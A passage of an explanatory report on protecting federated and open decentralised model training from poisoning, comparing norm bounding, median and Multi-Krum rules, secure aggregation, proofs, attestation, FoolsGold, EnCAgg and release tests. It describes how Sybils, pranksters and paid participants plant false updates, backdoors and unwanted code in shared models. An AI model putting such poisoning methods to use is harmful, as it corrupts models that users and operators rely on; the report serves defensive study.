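‖u‖ = √(u₁² + u₂² + … + u_d²)

If the norm ‖u‖ of an update u is above a limit τ, the rule multiplies every number in the update by τ/‖u‖. It then averages the updates as usual. With a limit of 2, an update of (3, 4), whose norm is 5, becomes (1.2, 1.6), which moves the model in the same direction but less far.

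The median rule and the trimmed mean both treat each parameter separately. The median rule takes the middle value. The trimmed mean drops the m largest and m smallest of the n values and averages the remaining n − 2m. The operator sets m to the number of attackers it expects in a round.

Multi-Krum scores each update as a whole by summing its distances to its n − m − 2 nearest neighbours, where the distance between two updates is the norm of their difference. In the version Fung and colleagues describe, the server drops the m updates with the highest scores and averages the rest.

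If nine honest phones each send an update of 1 to a one-parameter model and an attacker's phone sends −100, the plain average is (9 − 100) / 10 = −9.1, so one phone has reversed the direction of training. Limiting the size of each update to 2 turns the −100 into −2, which makes the average (9 − 2) / 10 = 0.7. The median of the original updates is 1, the same as it would be without the attacker.

Now suppose that three of the ten phones send −2. No update exceeds the limit, so norm bounding changes nothing. The average falls to (7 − 6) / 10 = 0.1, which means the three phones have cancelled most of the honest training.

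| Rule | One of ten sends −100 | Three of ten send −2 | Six of ten send −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | −9.1 | 0.1 | −0.8 |
| Norm bounding, limit 2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | −0.8 |
| Median | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| Trimmed mean, m = 1 | 1 | 0.25 | −0.88 |
| Multi-Krum, m = 1 | 1 | 0.33 | −1 |

The trimmed mean and Multi-Krum do worse than the median against three attackers only because the operator expected one. If m, the expected number of attackers, were set to 3, both would give 1. The median doesn't require this guess, but it fails suddenly once attackers are in the majority, when the result becomes exactly the value they sent.

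### What the rules cost

Shejwalkar and colleagues compared the rules on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs, using 1,000 clients and no attackers. The last column below shows how the server's work grows with the number of phones and parameters.

| Rule | Accuracy with no attack | Server's work grows with |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 86.6% | n × d |
| Norm bounding | 86.6% | n × d |
| Trimmed mean | 86.6% | n log n × d |
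| Multi-Krum | 86.2% | n² × d |
| Median | 84.2% | n log n × d |
| Krum, which keeps only one update | 46.9% | n² × d |

Memory may be a bigger obstacle than computing time. To take an average, the server can add each update to a running total and then delete it. To apply the other rules, it usually holds all the updates at once. With 6,500 phones and the largest of the 2023 Gboard models, the updates would take up about 166 gigabytes at four bytes per number. Multi-Krum would also have to compare about 21 million pairs of updates in every round. A data centre could manage this, but holding the updates would conflict with Google's policy of adding them together immediately and keeping no record of them.

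The filters can also stop the model from learning from honest people whose data is unusual. Suppose one phone in ten belongs to someone who uses a regional word, and the model has a parameter that changes only when people type that word. Nine phones send 0 and one sends 1. The plain average is 0.1, so the model gradually learns the word. The median is 0 in every round, so a model that uses it never learns the word. A trimmed mean with m = 1 drops the 1, and Multi-Krum drops that person's whole update. This round looks much like the one with the attacker, because the server again receives nine similar values and one outlier.

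Taking the median of the users' updates would stop a crowd from teaching the keyboard a false phrase, unless the crowd made up at least half of the round's participants. With a smaller crowd, the middle value would come from somebody who had not typed the phrase. The median also excludes real words that only a minority uses, so an operator cannot have this protection and still learn them.

Fung and colleagues tested Multi-Krum on ten honest clients, each holding images of a different handwritten digit, and on Sybils (false clients run by one attacker) that labelled 1s as 7s. The Sybils' updates resembled each other more than the honest clients' did, so Multi-Krum removed honest clients, even though the researchers had given it the exact number of Sybils.

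Using the median reduces accuracy even when nobody is attacking, but estimates of the loss vary. The median lost only 2.4 percentage points in Shejwalkar and colleagues' test, but *EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that it lost 20 points on the same photographs with 20 clients and a different model. The paper also covers a model trained to recommend news articles, a task in which users' interests differ as keyboard users' vocabularies do. With no attackers, plain averaging scored 65.2 and the median 54.1 on a measure where guessing scores about 50, so the median removed most of what the model could have learned.

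Norm bounding harms unusual users less than defences that discard their updates, because it only shrinks them. The operator has to choose the size limit. *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025) cites research in which a limit at the 90th percentile of honest updates stopped nearly all the harm from scaled-up backdoor attacks, though that limit also shrinks one honest update in ten.

### Filtering updates that the server cannot see

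Secure aggregation shows the server only the sum of the updates. In the first worked example, the sum is −91. Ten phones that each sent −9.1 would produce the same sum, so the server cannot use it to compute the median or detect that anything is wrong.

Bonawitz and colleagues' system offers a partial defence because it gives the server a separate total for each group of a few hundred phones. If the server divided 6,500 phones into 20 groups of 325, one enormous update would spoil only one total. The server could discard that total, though it would also lose the group's 324 honest updates. A false update of ordinary size would go unnoticed in its group's total.

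Cryptography can in principle calculate a median without revealing the individual values, but this takes a lot of computation. Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues (2026) explain why in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning*. An ordinary sorting program compares two numbers and chooses its next steps based on which is larger. Anyone watching those steps could learn something about the numbers, so a private version must do the same work whatever the numbers are. Even a single comparison then takes a fair amount of computation, and a median for millions of parameters needs a great many comparisons.

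Researchers have still built combined systems. Lesaignoux and colleagues list two that compute rules like Multi-Krum on data split between several parties, one that compares the directions of encrypted updates, and one that uses trusted hardware. Their own system, from September 2026, instead lets outsiders check that the server applied its filter correctly, but the server sees every update, and the system is designed for a small group of organisations. They left out secure aggregation because solving everything at once was too much for one paper.

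*SLVR* (2025) describes a protocol that checks hidden updates in two ways. It compares each update's norm with a multiple of the median norm, and it tests the client's new model on other clients' examples to see whether accuracy has risen or fallen since the previous round. The accuracy test could catch a harmful update of ordinary size, which norm bounding cannot do. But phones would have to supply test examples as well as updates, and pranksters could supply false examples.

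### Proofs that an update is small enough

A more modest aim is to enforce norm bounding, which limits the size of each update, while the updates stay hidden. Under ordinary secure aggregation, the phone applies the limit itself, so an altered app can skip it. A zero-knowledge proof solves this by letting the phone prove that its update is within the limit without revealing anything else about it.

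Deshmukh (2024) explains in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* how a system called RoFL does this. The phone puts its values in cryptographic commitments, which hide the values and prevent the phone from changing them later. It then attaches a proof that the values obey the limit. The server can add up commitments without seeing the values inside, so it can also check that they match the masked updates.

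RoFL has a serious drawback on a large network because, according to Ma and colleagues, the server has to abandon the whole round when it catches anyone cheating. At the 0.01 per cent share discussed earlier, cheats could stop almost half of Gboard's rounds just by sending bad proofs.

Armadillo, designed by Ma and colleagues, removes cheating clients and finishes the round. An older system, ACORN-robust, can do this too, but it typically takes 9 to 13 exchanges between the server and the phones, while Armadillo takes three. Each exchange means waiting for slow phones. In simulations with 1,000 clients, Armadillo took 37 to 55 seconds per round and ACORN-robust took at least 203 to 341. The comparison is slightly indirect because nobody had built ACORN-robust, so Ma and colleagues had to estimate its computing time.

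These times are for tiny models. For a model with about 16,000 parameters, each client needed 15 seconds of computing on one core of an Apple M4, a fast laptop and tablet processor. If the work grew in proportion to the number of parameters, a phone as fast as an M4 would need between 37 minutes and an hour and a half per round for the 2023 Gboard models, which have millions of parameters, and would have to upload between 77 and 205 megabytes. *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) confirms that designers still keep such proofs simple to limit the clients' work. As of 2026, proofs are practical for small models but probably not for a phone keyboard.

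Trusted hardware is further along, since Google already uses it for Gboard. Google's program can apply the limit inside the sealed processors, so the phone doesn't have to prove that its update is within the limit. The same program could also calculate a median or compare updates without showing them to anyone. It would still have trouble distinguishing malicious updates from those of honest people with unusual data.

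None of these methods makes norm bounding better at detecting false updates. In the second worked example, each of the three phones that sent −2 could prove that its update was within the limit.

### Attestation and caps on data

Most of these limits are only as reliable as the app that applies them. Attestation gives the operator some assurance that a phone is running the genuine app, which will shrink its update and stop training on command. But Bonawitz and colleagues acknowledged that attestation would not stop "content farms using uncompromised phones to steer a model", and left that problem unsolved.

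*Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats* (2025) proposes remote attestation as a defence against Byzantine clients, meaning clients that may send anything.

The cap on examples per phone, which Shejwalkar and colleagues recommend against false data, can also stop a phone from exaggerating its number of examples to get more weight in federated averaging. Norm bounding misses this abuse. In the three-phone example from the first section, Ben's phone had 30 of the 100 examples. If it reported 30,000, its weight would rise from 30 per cent to 99.8 per cent, and its update could be small enough to pass any norm limit and still determine the result.

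The operator can prevent this by capping the reported number or giving every phone equal weight, as Gboard does. Bursztein recommends similar limits for any system that learns from the public, so that a small group of people or internet addresses cannot supply a large part of the training data. One option is to give less weight to each additional example from the same person. These limits require few resources and work with secure aggregation.

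### Looking for updates that are too similar

Most filters look for updates that differ from the rest. FoolsGold, by Fung and colleagues, instead looks for updates that are suspiciously alike, because Sybils with the same goal tend to push the model in the same direction, while honest people's updates vary with their data.

FoolsGold compares each pair of updates by cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. A client's initial weight is one minus its highest similarity to any other client. FoolsGold then rescales the weights so that the largest is 1, and pushes high weights towards 1 and low ones towards 0.

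If two Sybils have a similarity of 0.99 to each other, and no honest client's highest similarity exceeds 0.10, each Sybil starts with a weight of 0.01 and each honest client with at least 0.90. Rescaling leaves the Sybils' weights at about 0.01, and the last step reduces them to zero. An extra step lowers the similarity score of whichever client looks less suspicious overall, to protect honest clients that happen to resemble a Sybil.

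In one test, FoolsGold protected ten honest clients from 990 Sybils, which no rule that relies on an honest majority could have done. FoolsGold did worst against a single attacker, because there were no accomplices sending similar updates. In one such test, it penalised an honest client as if it were colluding with the attacker.

That weakness matters on phones, because if 0.01 per cent of them were compromised, only about 14 per cent of Gboard's rounds would include two or more compromised phones. The full method can add up each client's updates over many rounds to make accomplices easier to recognise, although most of the tests left this out. An anonymous system cannot keep such a history. Fung and colleagues acknowledge that FoolsGold cannot be used with secure aggregation, because it needs the server to see each update.

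Honest users can also type the same thing, as millions do when they send greetings on New Year's Eve. FoolsGold might penalise them for this similarity. It might also miss a crowd spreading a false phrase, because the members' other messages have nothing in common.

EnCAgg, from May 2026, tries to avoid both kinds of mistake by starting with a few clients that the operator knows are honest. The server reduces each update to a point with two coordinates, measured along the directions in which the updates differ most. It uses the distance between two of the trusted clients to decide how close together points must be to form a group, then looks for the group that includes the trusted clients or lies nearest to them. A small neural network adds artificial points around the edge of this group to link it to honest clients farther out. The server groups the points again, removes the artificial ones,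 and averages the original updates of the clients that remain.

On CIFAR-10, with 60 per cent of clients malicious, EnCAgg kept accuracy above 80 per cent in all three attacks tested, while plain averaging fell below 17 per cent. With no attackers, EnCAgg lowered accuracy by about half a percentage point. It also remained fairly effective against an attacker who knew how its filter worked.

These results come from simulations with 20 to 50 clients, at least 5 per cent of them malicious, a far larger share than is likely on phones. Removing EnCAgg's neural network, its most elaborate part, lowered performance on the news task by only about 0.1 points.

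To use EnCAgg, a keyboard app's operator would need to see every phone's update and identify some trusted phones in every round. It could use its employees' phones, but employees of a technology company do not write like everyone else. Users whose updates differed most from the employees' would be the most likely to lose their influence on the model.

### Can the operator learn whom to trust?

In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues at Meta (2022) tested whether a machine-learning system could decide which users to believe based partly on what they had told it before. They created a benchmark called SafetyMix, in which a model learns to tell safe messages from offensive ones using labels from users. These users include helpers, who label messages correctly, and trolls, who don't.

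Each experiment had 200 training messages, about ten per user, and half the users were trolls. The ordinary trolls gave the wrong label 80 per cent of the time. Others labelled everything safe, chose labels at random, or supplied only subtly offensive messages and labelled them safe. Ju and colleagues called the last group gaslight trolls.

To find false labels, the researchers trained a model on part of the data and used it to predict the labels in the rest. One filter removed every example on which the model and the user disagreed. Another removed all of a user's examples if they disagreed too often. A third did both, removing the worst users and then the doubtful examples from everyone else. The table shows the finished model's error rate, including what it would have been if the researchers had removed all the false examples and nothing else.

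| Users | No filter | Remove examples | Remove users | Remove both | Perfect removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All helpers | 4% | 5% | 6% | 5% | 4% |
| Half ordinary trolls | 31% | 19% | 23% | 12% | 8% |
| Half label everything safe | 21% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 6% |
| Half often label at random | 16% | 8% | 13% | 8% | 6% |
| Half gaslight trolls | 21% | 31% | 38% | 28% | 5% |

Ju and colleagues conclude that judging users across many examples works better than judging each example alone. Their results support this only when the system also judges individual examples. Against ordinary trolls, removing whole users worked worse than removing individual examples, because it also threw away the trolls' correct labels. All three filters (by user, by example and by both) did more harm than good against gaslight trolls.

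A softer method scores each message's trustworthiness as a weighted average of the message's own score and the average score of the same user's other messages. With equal weights, a message that scores 0.6 from a user whose other messages average 0.2 gets 0.4. This method did not hurt performance when all users were honest, and it cut the error rate to 15 per cent when ordinary trolls were present.

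The researchers also tested the softer method on 527 real messages that people had sent to Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3, and it identified bad messages better than a filter that looked at each one separately. Paid reviewers judged 31 per cent of the human messages in this dataset to be poor, and 42 per cent of those to be rude or inappropriate. Behaviour depends heavily on the product, and people probably provoke a chatbot more often than they type nonsense on a keyboard.

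Google's old system for Gboard could not judge users over time on its servers, because phones took part anonymously and only a few times each. *Untargeted Poisoning Attack Detection in Federated Learning via Behavior Attestation* (2021) proposes checking whether each client's model moves towards the shared one over time, how much the direction of its updates changes, and whether its accuracy improves. All three checks require a stored record for every client, so they are also hard to use when phones take part anonymously and rarely.

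The phone already has its owner's history, so the genuine app could compare the shared model's predictions with everything the owner typed recently and withhold the update if they matched too poorly. Nobody else would need to know who the owner was. Attestation would give the operator some assurance that the app ran the check.

The method is difficult to apply to a keyboard model, which is usually wrong even for typical users. The Gboard model that Bonawitz and colleagues describe predicted the right next word with its first choice only 16.4 per cent of the time. It would be wrong more often for people who write in dialect or mix two languages, so a strict threshold would exclude them. SafetyMix had only two possible labels and a model that was nearly always right when its data was clean. The method may therefore suit a spam filter much better than a keyboard.

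### Testing the model before release

The operator can examine the finished model even when it cannot see the updates. Bonawitz and colleagues relied on live tests of each trained model to detect inferior ones.

Bursztein recommends two kinds of test for any model that learns from the public. In the first, the model must correctly handle a fixed "golden" dataset of normal examples and known attacks before release. The operator chooses this data, so pranksters cannot influence it. The second compares the new model with the previous one. The operator can run both on the same inputs without showing users the new model's answers, try the new model on a small share of users, or test it on past data.

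A fixed test set catches large general losses but can miss small ones. With 10,000 test predictions and an accuracy of about 16.4 per cent, the standard error is 0.37 percentage points, so chance could easily hide a real loss of half a percentage point. Comparing models on the same sentences reduces this uncertainty, as does using a larger test set.

Finding a backdoor or a false phrase is harder because the operator does not know what to look for. A sensible approach would be to give the new model and the previous one a long list of sentence openings, including names, brands and political terms, and have someone review the suggestions that changed most. This could reveal a campaign that nobody had thought to test for, but it would also flag new slang and real news, and it would miss any opening not on the list. The operator should also compare the new model with some older versions, since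 a slow attack might change very little between releases.

If a bad model gets through, the operator can go back to an earlier one. Bonawitz and colleagues' server saved the model after every round, which makes this easy when the damage started recently. A backdoor planted halfway through training would be in every later copy, so going back to a clean one would lose all the honest training since then. The operator also could not remove the culprits' contributions and repeat the rest, because the server never kept the individual updates. Bursztein advises companies to decide in advance who will respond to such incidents and how to pause the system. For a single offensive suggestion, blocking the phrase in the app would probably be quicker than replacing the model.

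The table shows which defences are likely to help against which participants. Some entries are inferences, since nobody has tested all these defences on a real phone network.

| Defence | Lone prankster | Crowd typing one phrase | Expert with an altered app | Many fake phones | Works with secure aggregation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm bounding | Limits an already tiny effect | Little help | Stops oversized updates only | Limits each phone but not their total | Yes, on the phone or with proofs |
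| Median, trimmed mean, Multi-Krum | Yes | Often, but also blocks rare honest words | Yes, if few are in the round | Only up to a certain number | Too costly for phones so far |
| Data cap and equal weights | Limits the effect | Limits each member | Stops false example counts | Limits each phone | Yes |
| Attestation | No | No | Yes, unless the expert gets past it | Yes, but not farms of real phones | Yes |
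| FoolsGold | No | Uncertain | Weak against one phone | Yes, if their updates are alike | No |
| EnCAgg | Untested | Untested | Yes, in small simulations | Yes, in small simulations | No |
| Judging users over time | Yes, if most of their data is false | Unlikely, as most of their text is normal | No, if the phone does the judging | No, if new identities are cheap | Only on the phone |
| Release tests and rollback | Rarely needed | Yes, if a test includes the phrase | Large losses, but few backdoors | Large losses, but few backdoors | Yes |

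## What changes when anyone may join a training run for a large model?

Some projects train large language models on strangers' computers because they lack the thousands of processors that big companies own. Unlike a keyboard company that trains on phones, they don't need participants' data. Participants connect their own processors over the internet, train on public web text that the project supplies, and share updates much as phones do. Developers call a run permissionless if people can join without anyone's approval.

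Public data makes contributions much easier to check, because anyone can repeat a participant's calculation without reading private messages. But open runs have far fewer participants. The largest one described below took the average of at most 20 updates in each round, so each participant had at least 5 per cent of the weight, compared with 0.015 per cent for a phone in a Gboard round. Shejwalkar and colleagues' proposed ceiling of 0.01 per cent for altered updates can't apply to a run this small, because a single altered update would exceed it.

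Some projects also pay participants in cryptocurrency, which gives people a reason to cheat even if they wish the model no harm. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, describe two ways to free-ride, or earn money without working. A participant can copy somebody else's update before the deadline, or register several times and submit the same update from each account. The copied update may be good, but the project pays more than once for the same work. Participants may also send faulty updates while trying in good faith to raise their pay. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026) warns that existing payment schemes, which reward either hours of computing or an estimate of each person's contribution to the model, leave room for free-riding.

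### Repeating the work

SETI@home's double-checking halved its computing power. *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues, 2022) describes a protocol, first published in 2021, that requires less extra computation. It lets a group train a model together without a trusted central server.

A random number known to everyone determines which public examples each computer trains on. Each computer then publishes a hash of its update, a short fingerprint that would change if the update did. After the updates have gone into the model, a random draw that nobody can predict or influence picks a few checkers and the computers they will check. A checker skips its own training for one step and recalculates the other computer's update. If the fingerprints differ, the checker accuses the other computer, and everybody repeats the calculation. The group then bans the cheat,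 or the accuser if the accusation was false.

Gorbunov and colleagues tested this on an image classifier with 16 computers, seven of them malicious. These seven behaved honestly for 1,000 steps, then attacked at every step. Depending on the test, they reversed their updates, used false labels, or coordinated small changes that were hard to tell from normal variation. The group usually banned all seven within 150 steps. With two checkers per step, which used an eighth of the computing power, the model regained its earlier accuracy after every type of attack. One checker was enough for every type except the small coordinated changes.

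Random checks work well against repeated attacks. With two checkers, each computer has about a one in eight chance of being checked at each step, and nine of the other 15 computers are honest. An attacker therefore has about a 7.5 per cent chance of being checked by an honest computer at each step, and only a 2 per cent chance of avoiding this for 50 steps. But a single attack escapes an honest checker more than 92 per cent of the time, so the protocol also uses a clipping rule, similar to norm bounding, to limit how far one update can move the average.

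Someone who joins midway must do honest work for many steps before their updates count. One person can still register many identities, but must supply computing power for each.

### Scoring the work

Exact repetition leaves no room for participants to improve on the standard method, for example by training on more text than the project asked for. Lidin and colleagues wanted to reward such improvements, so their system, Gauntlet, scores an update by what it does to the model. If L is the model's error on a random sample of text, w its parameters and Δ the update, then

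score = L(w) − L(w + βΔ)

where β shrinks the update to make the measurement less noisy. If the error falls from 3.000 to 2.998, the score is 0.002. Scores jump around from round to round, so the validator, the participant who does the scoring, ranks people against each other and keeps a running rating for each, as online games do for players.

To catch copying, Gauntlet assigns each participant different text to train on. An honest update should reduce the model's error more on that text than on other text. Gauntlet records +1 when it does and −1 otherwise, and keeps a running average. Someone who copies an update trained on other text will get +1 about as often as −1, so their average will be near zero. Gauntlet multiplies the rating by this average, so the copier's overall score is also near zero. Pay rises with the square of a participant's lead over the lowest score, which makes one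 strong entry more profitable than several weak ones.

Lidin and colleagues used Gauntlet to train a language model with 1.2 billion parameters over 20,000 rounds, in a run that anyone could join. Each round averaged the updates of the 15 highest-scoring participants. The finished model did about as well on three standard tests as one trained conventionally. It learned faster than the conventional model in the first half of the run, which suggests that the payments encouraged people to do extra work.

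However, the validator could measure the effect of only five updates per round, so at least ten of the 15 updates added to the model did not get this test in that round. A participant could earn a high rating honestly and then send one bad update. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge this risk and reduce it by scaling all updates to the same size. They report that scaling significantly reduced the harm from faulty or malicious participants, but give no figures. A backdoor might pass the test even if the validator checked every update.

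Participants can also earn rewards for work containing harmful content that anyone could read. *Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) studied decentralised reinforcement learning, in which participants share written answers to maths or coding problems instead of model updates. An automatic check rewards answers with the right result and format, and everyone trains on the pooled answers. The reward applies to the whole answer, so a model also learns anything else the answer contains.

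In most of the experiments, one participant in four was malicious and shared answers that earned the reward but included something unwanted. The honest participants' models learned to include it too. In some cases, it appeared in nearly all their answers within 50 rounds. The attack was most successful with an irrelevant phrase and least successful with unwanted code, which still appeared in more than half of the honest models' programs.

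Blagoev and colleagues tested two defences. One checks how likely the shared model would have been to write each answer, which works best when everyone has the same model. The other uses a separate language model to judge the answers. The defences stopped every attack except one that made answers needlessly long, since an honest answer can be long too.

### The open runs of 2026

Two large open runs had reported results by the middle of 2026. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the larger one, which used Gauntlet. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes the other, Pluralis-8B, which split the model into seven consecutive parts so that each participant needed to hold only one.

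| | Covenant-72B | Pluralis-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 72 billion | 8.6 billion |
| Training text | 1.1 trillion tokens | 500 billion tokens |
| Outside participants | At least 70 | 330 machines |
| Limit at any one time | 20 updates counted per round | 60 machines |
| Minimum equipment | Eight B200 data-centre processors | One graphics card with 24 GB of memory, and 80 GB of main memory |
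| Main protection | Scoring of updates | Checks on joining, and averaging only on the operator's machines |

On average, 24.4 participants submitted an update in each round of Covenant-72B and 16.9 had theirs accepted. The organisers kept more participants than places so that they could replace anyone who dropped out, and Gauntlet rejected poor updates as well as dishonest ones, so the 31 per cent of submissions that were not accepted is not a measure of cheating. The finished model scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, slightly above the 65.6 per cent of Meta's Llama 2 70B from 2023.

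Hardly anyone could afford to take part. Cruz estimates in *Orion-100B* that the required equipment costs about $50 an hour. Cruz works on a competing system, but the price explains why a casual prankster would stay away. An attacker with a serious motive could occupy one of the 20 places for $1,200 a day, and would earn some of that back in tokens by behaving well between attacks.

Pluralis-8B was open to owners of powerful home computers, and its operator relied mainly on controlling who got in. Participants had to log in and prove that they were running unmodified software. They then received a digital pass that soon expired, so the operator could exclude someone by refusing to renew it. Outsiders never handled the first or last part of the model. The operator received 3.3 million requests to join from 612 internet addresses and rejected 99.98 per cent of the requests, mostly because the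 run was full. Fewer than 0.5 per cent failed for reasons that included altered software, but that figure also covers outdated software and blocked connections, so it does not show how many people were trying to cheat. Avraham and colleagues attribute the run's disturbances to network trouble and participants leaving, not to sabotage.

The clearest record of sabotage is from June 2025, when Cruz's team invited anyone to help train a 15-billion-parameter model and the system "fell over almost immediately" because of overload and adversarial attacks. Cruz does not say what the attackers did or how much of the failure they caused. The team went back to a model a tenth of the size for most of the following year. Its 2026 run, Orion-100B, was larger than Covenant-72B but used 48 rented processors for about two days, and the team still plans to admit strangers later. Another network, Psyche, also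 planned to begin with approved participants, according to Nous Research's *Democratizing AI*.

Covenant-72B's developers left their network in April 2026, and BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) reported that those who remained planned a far larger model for May. Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* describes a 10-billion-parameter model they have released. Participants compete to improve the current best model, and a challenger model replaces it only if its predictions are better by a statistically reliable margin. This rule stops anyone from making the model worse in general, but a winning challenger could still contain a backdoor.

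### Which checks would work on phones?

Phones are too weak to join runs like these. Even Pluralis-8B required a graphics card with more memory than most phones have in total, and Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* puts typical upload speeds at only about 60 megabits per second. The operator of a keyboard app could still use some of the checks from these runs.

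The operator cannot check a phone's work by repeating it, because the operator does not have the text. Even with the text, repeating the work would show only that the phone had trained correctly on what its owner typed, which is also true of a prankster's phone. Gorbunov and colleagues offer guarantees only when all participants draw on the same data. They cite a proof that no method can guarantee arbitrarily high accuracy when participants' data differ and some participants are malicious. Gauntlet's test for copying doesn't carry over either, because an operator cannot assign people things to type.

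Scoring updates is more promising, since the operator could use its own test sentences. It would have enough computing power, because Gboard's models are roughly 200 to 500 times smaller than the one trained with Gauntlet. But secure aggregation hides individual updates, and a few sentences from one phone change the model so little that the update's score would be mostly chance. Gauntlet averages out this noise over many rounds, but a phone usually takes part in only a few. The operator could instead score the totals that secure aggregation reveals for each group of phones, which would catch a serious attack but not a prank.

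A trial period for new phones would make fake ones more expensive, but it would also waste much of the training. If Google had ignored each phone's first contribution to the Japanese model, it would have lost 8.5 million of 19.5 million contributions, or 44 per cent. Pranksters with real phones would still pass the trial.

Most of the remaining protections already have equivalents on phones. Gauntlet's scaling of updates has much the same effect as norm bounding, Pluralis-8B's software check is a form of attestation, and comparing a challenger with the current best model resembles a release test. Pluralis-8B's expiring passes would let the operator exclude a particular phone, but the operator would have to recognise that phone, which Google designed its system not to do.

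Paying keyboard users would give some of them a reason to invent text, as some people invent answers in paid surveys. Organizers of open training runs can catch much of the similar cheating there because they know what each participant was supposed to compute. A keyboard operator has no correct text to compare with what a user typed.

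## Can a business rely on a model trained by consumers' devices?

A business can rely on a model trained by consumers' devices for many everyday features, as long as a wrong answer does little harm and the user can see that it is wrong. For decisions about money or health, consumer training alone is a weak basis, because nobody can guarantee that the model contains no planted errors or trace an error to the person who planted it.

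How a business can deal with this depends on who trains the model and on whose devices. The business may use a model that another company trained on the public's phones, as a phone maker does when it installs Gboard. It may train a model on its own customers' devices, as Google does. Or it may train with known partners, or on devices it manages, such as company phones and factory machines.

| | Uses a model the public trained | Trains on its customers' devices | Trains with partners or on managed devices |
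|---|---|---|---|
| Knows who took part | No | Only if it links training to accounts | Yes |
| Sets the limits on updates | No | Yes | Yes, alone or by agreement |
| Can test the model | Only the finished one | After every round | After every round |
| Can have someone check the data behind an update | No | No | Usually |
| Can exclude a culprit | No | Only if it can identify one | Yes |

A bank that trained a model through its app would have one advantage over Google. It has already checked its customers' identities, so it could record which accounts took part in each round. But customers would lose the anonymity that Google's engineers worked to provide, and the bank still could not see the data on customers' phones.

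### Consumer and enterprise systems

In his IBM slides *Enterprise Challenges in Federated AI Solutions*, Dinesh Verma (2021) compares what makes federated learning difficult and what makes it easier in consumer and enterprise systems. The difficulties he lists for consumer systems are malicious participants, guaranteeing privacy and the small amount of data on each device. He lists different difficulties for enterprise systems, such as data in different formats and sites that cannot all train at the same time. He also lists "business arrangements for trust/security" among the things that make enterprise systems easier.

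Verma lists advantages for consumer systems too, including the law of large numbers, which means that the average of many independent contributions settles close to the true average. This corrects for honest mistakes, but not for a campaign whose members all make the same error.

Verma's enterprise examples include subsidiaries of one company, firms that have just merged, banks that use the same IT contractor, hospitals working with a research centre, and allied armies. In most of these, the participants share an owner or have a formal agreement before training starts. They can rely on trust that already exists, whereas a keyboard company would have to create it among millions of strangers.

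### What a contract adds

Verma does not describe the terms of these business arrangements. An ordinary contract could provide known identities, a right to audit, liability for damage and a way to exclude a partner, none of which an aggregation rule can provide.

A business first needs to know who is taking part in the training, because the other requirements depend on it. *IBM Federated Learning* (Ludwig, Baracaldo and colleagues, 2020) describes a server that waits for the partners to register before it starts training. The server keeps a list of them, a log of the process and the combined models. If an engineer finds that the model went wrong in a particular round, they can look up who was taking part.

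If one hospital's update looks odd, the cause may be an attack or an unusual group of patients, and the update alone may not show which. An auditor with the right to visit the hospital can find out by checking the patient records there, without copying them or showing them to the other partners. The hospital can also check its own data before training. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that organisations can inspect what individual customers have supplied and remove contributions that are far larger than average.

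Liability discourages attacks only if there is a reasonable chance of identifying the culprit. Suppose a partner could gain $1 million by spoiling a shared model and had a one in five chance of getting caught. The penalty would have to exceed $5 million to outweigh the expected gain. If the chance were one in 100,000, it would have to exceed $100 billion. The chance of catching the owner of an anonymous phone is closer to the second figure, so threatening phone owners with a penalty would achieve very little.

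Shejwalkar and colleagues suggest that a company might poison a competitor's model to make its own service look better, and that lowering the model's accuracy by a few percentage points would be enough.

Exclusion also works better on organisations than on individual users, because a banned prankster can rejoin with another phone, while an expelled bank cannot easily return under a new identity.

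A contract between partners does not remove their obligations to other people. A hospital might recover money from the partner that spoiled its model, but it would still be responsible to its patients. In *Federated learning*, a report for the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, Shteyn, Kollnig and Inverarity (2023) conclude from interviews with experts that companies cannot usually use federated learning to reduce their liability under data protection or copyright law.

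### Where contracts fail

A contract with a partner doesn't bind a criminal who breaks into the partner's computers or bribes one of its employees. The false updates would arrive from the right organisation with the right credentials. Organisations also get hacked far more often than the one-in-a-million rate of misbehaviour used earlier for individuals. If each of ten partners had a 2 per cent chance per year of a break-in that reached its training system, the group would have an 18 per cent chance of at least one.

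Each partner also has much more influence than a phone. With ten equal partners, each has 10 per cent of the weight in every round, about 650 times as much as one phone in a Gboard round. A single organisation that sent altered updates could wreck a model trained by plain averaging, so partners still need norm bounding. Taking the median would protect them better against one hacked member, but it would also keep the group from learning about a new type of fraud that only one bank had seen.

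Devices that a business manages have a similar weakness. The business knows which employee has each phone and can remove any phone from training. But it probably controls them all through the same management software, so an intruder who took over that software could alter every client at once. No aggregation rule can protect a model when an attacker controls all the clients.

Public demonstrations of enterprise systems have not always tested for malicious participants. *Data pipeline challenges of privacy preserving federated learning* (2024), from the UK government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, reviews a set of prize challenges in which the data contained nothing invalid or poisoned. Some entries could withstand certain kinds of malicious behaviour, but the rules did not require them to handle participants who sent false data or impersonated others. The unit expects that methods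 for validating hidden contributions will help prevent poisoning, but says researchers are still adapting them to private federated learning.

Moorfields Eye Hospital in London is an example of how an organisation handles trust. Shteyn and colleagues describe a project, begun in 2020, to use data from the hospital's sites to train models that diagnose eye disease. The hospital's information security team approved the technical set-up, and an internal committee approved the project after a data protection assessment. Training began with public data, then moved to anonymised records that only staff with existing permission could use. These steps would not detect a false update, but they limit who could send one, so the hospital would have few people to question.

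### Why a low average error may not be enough

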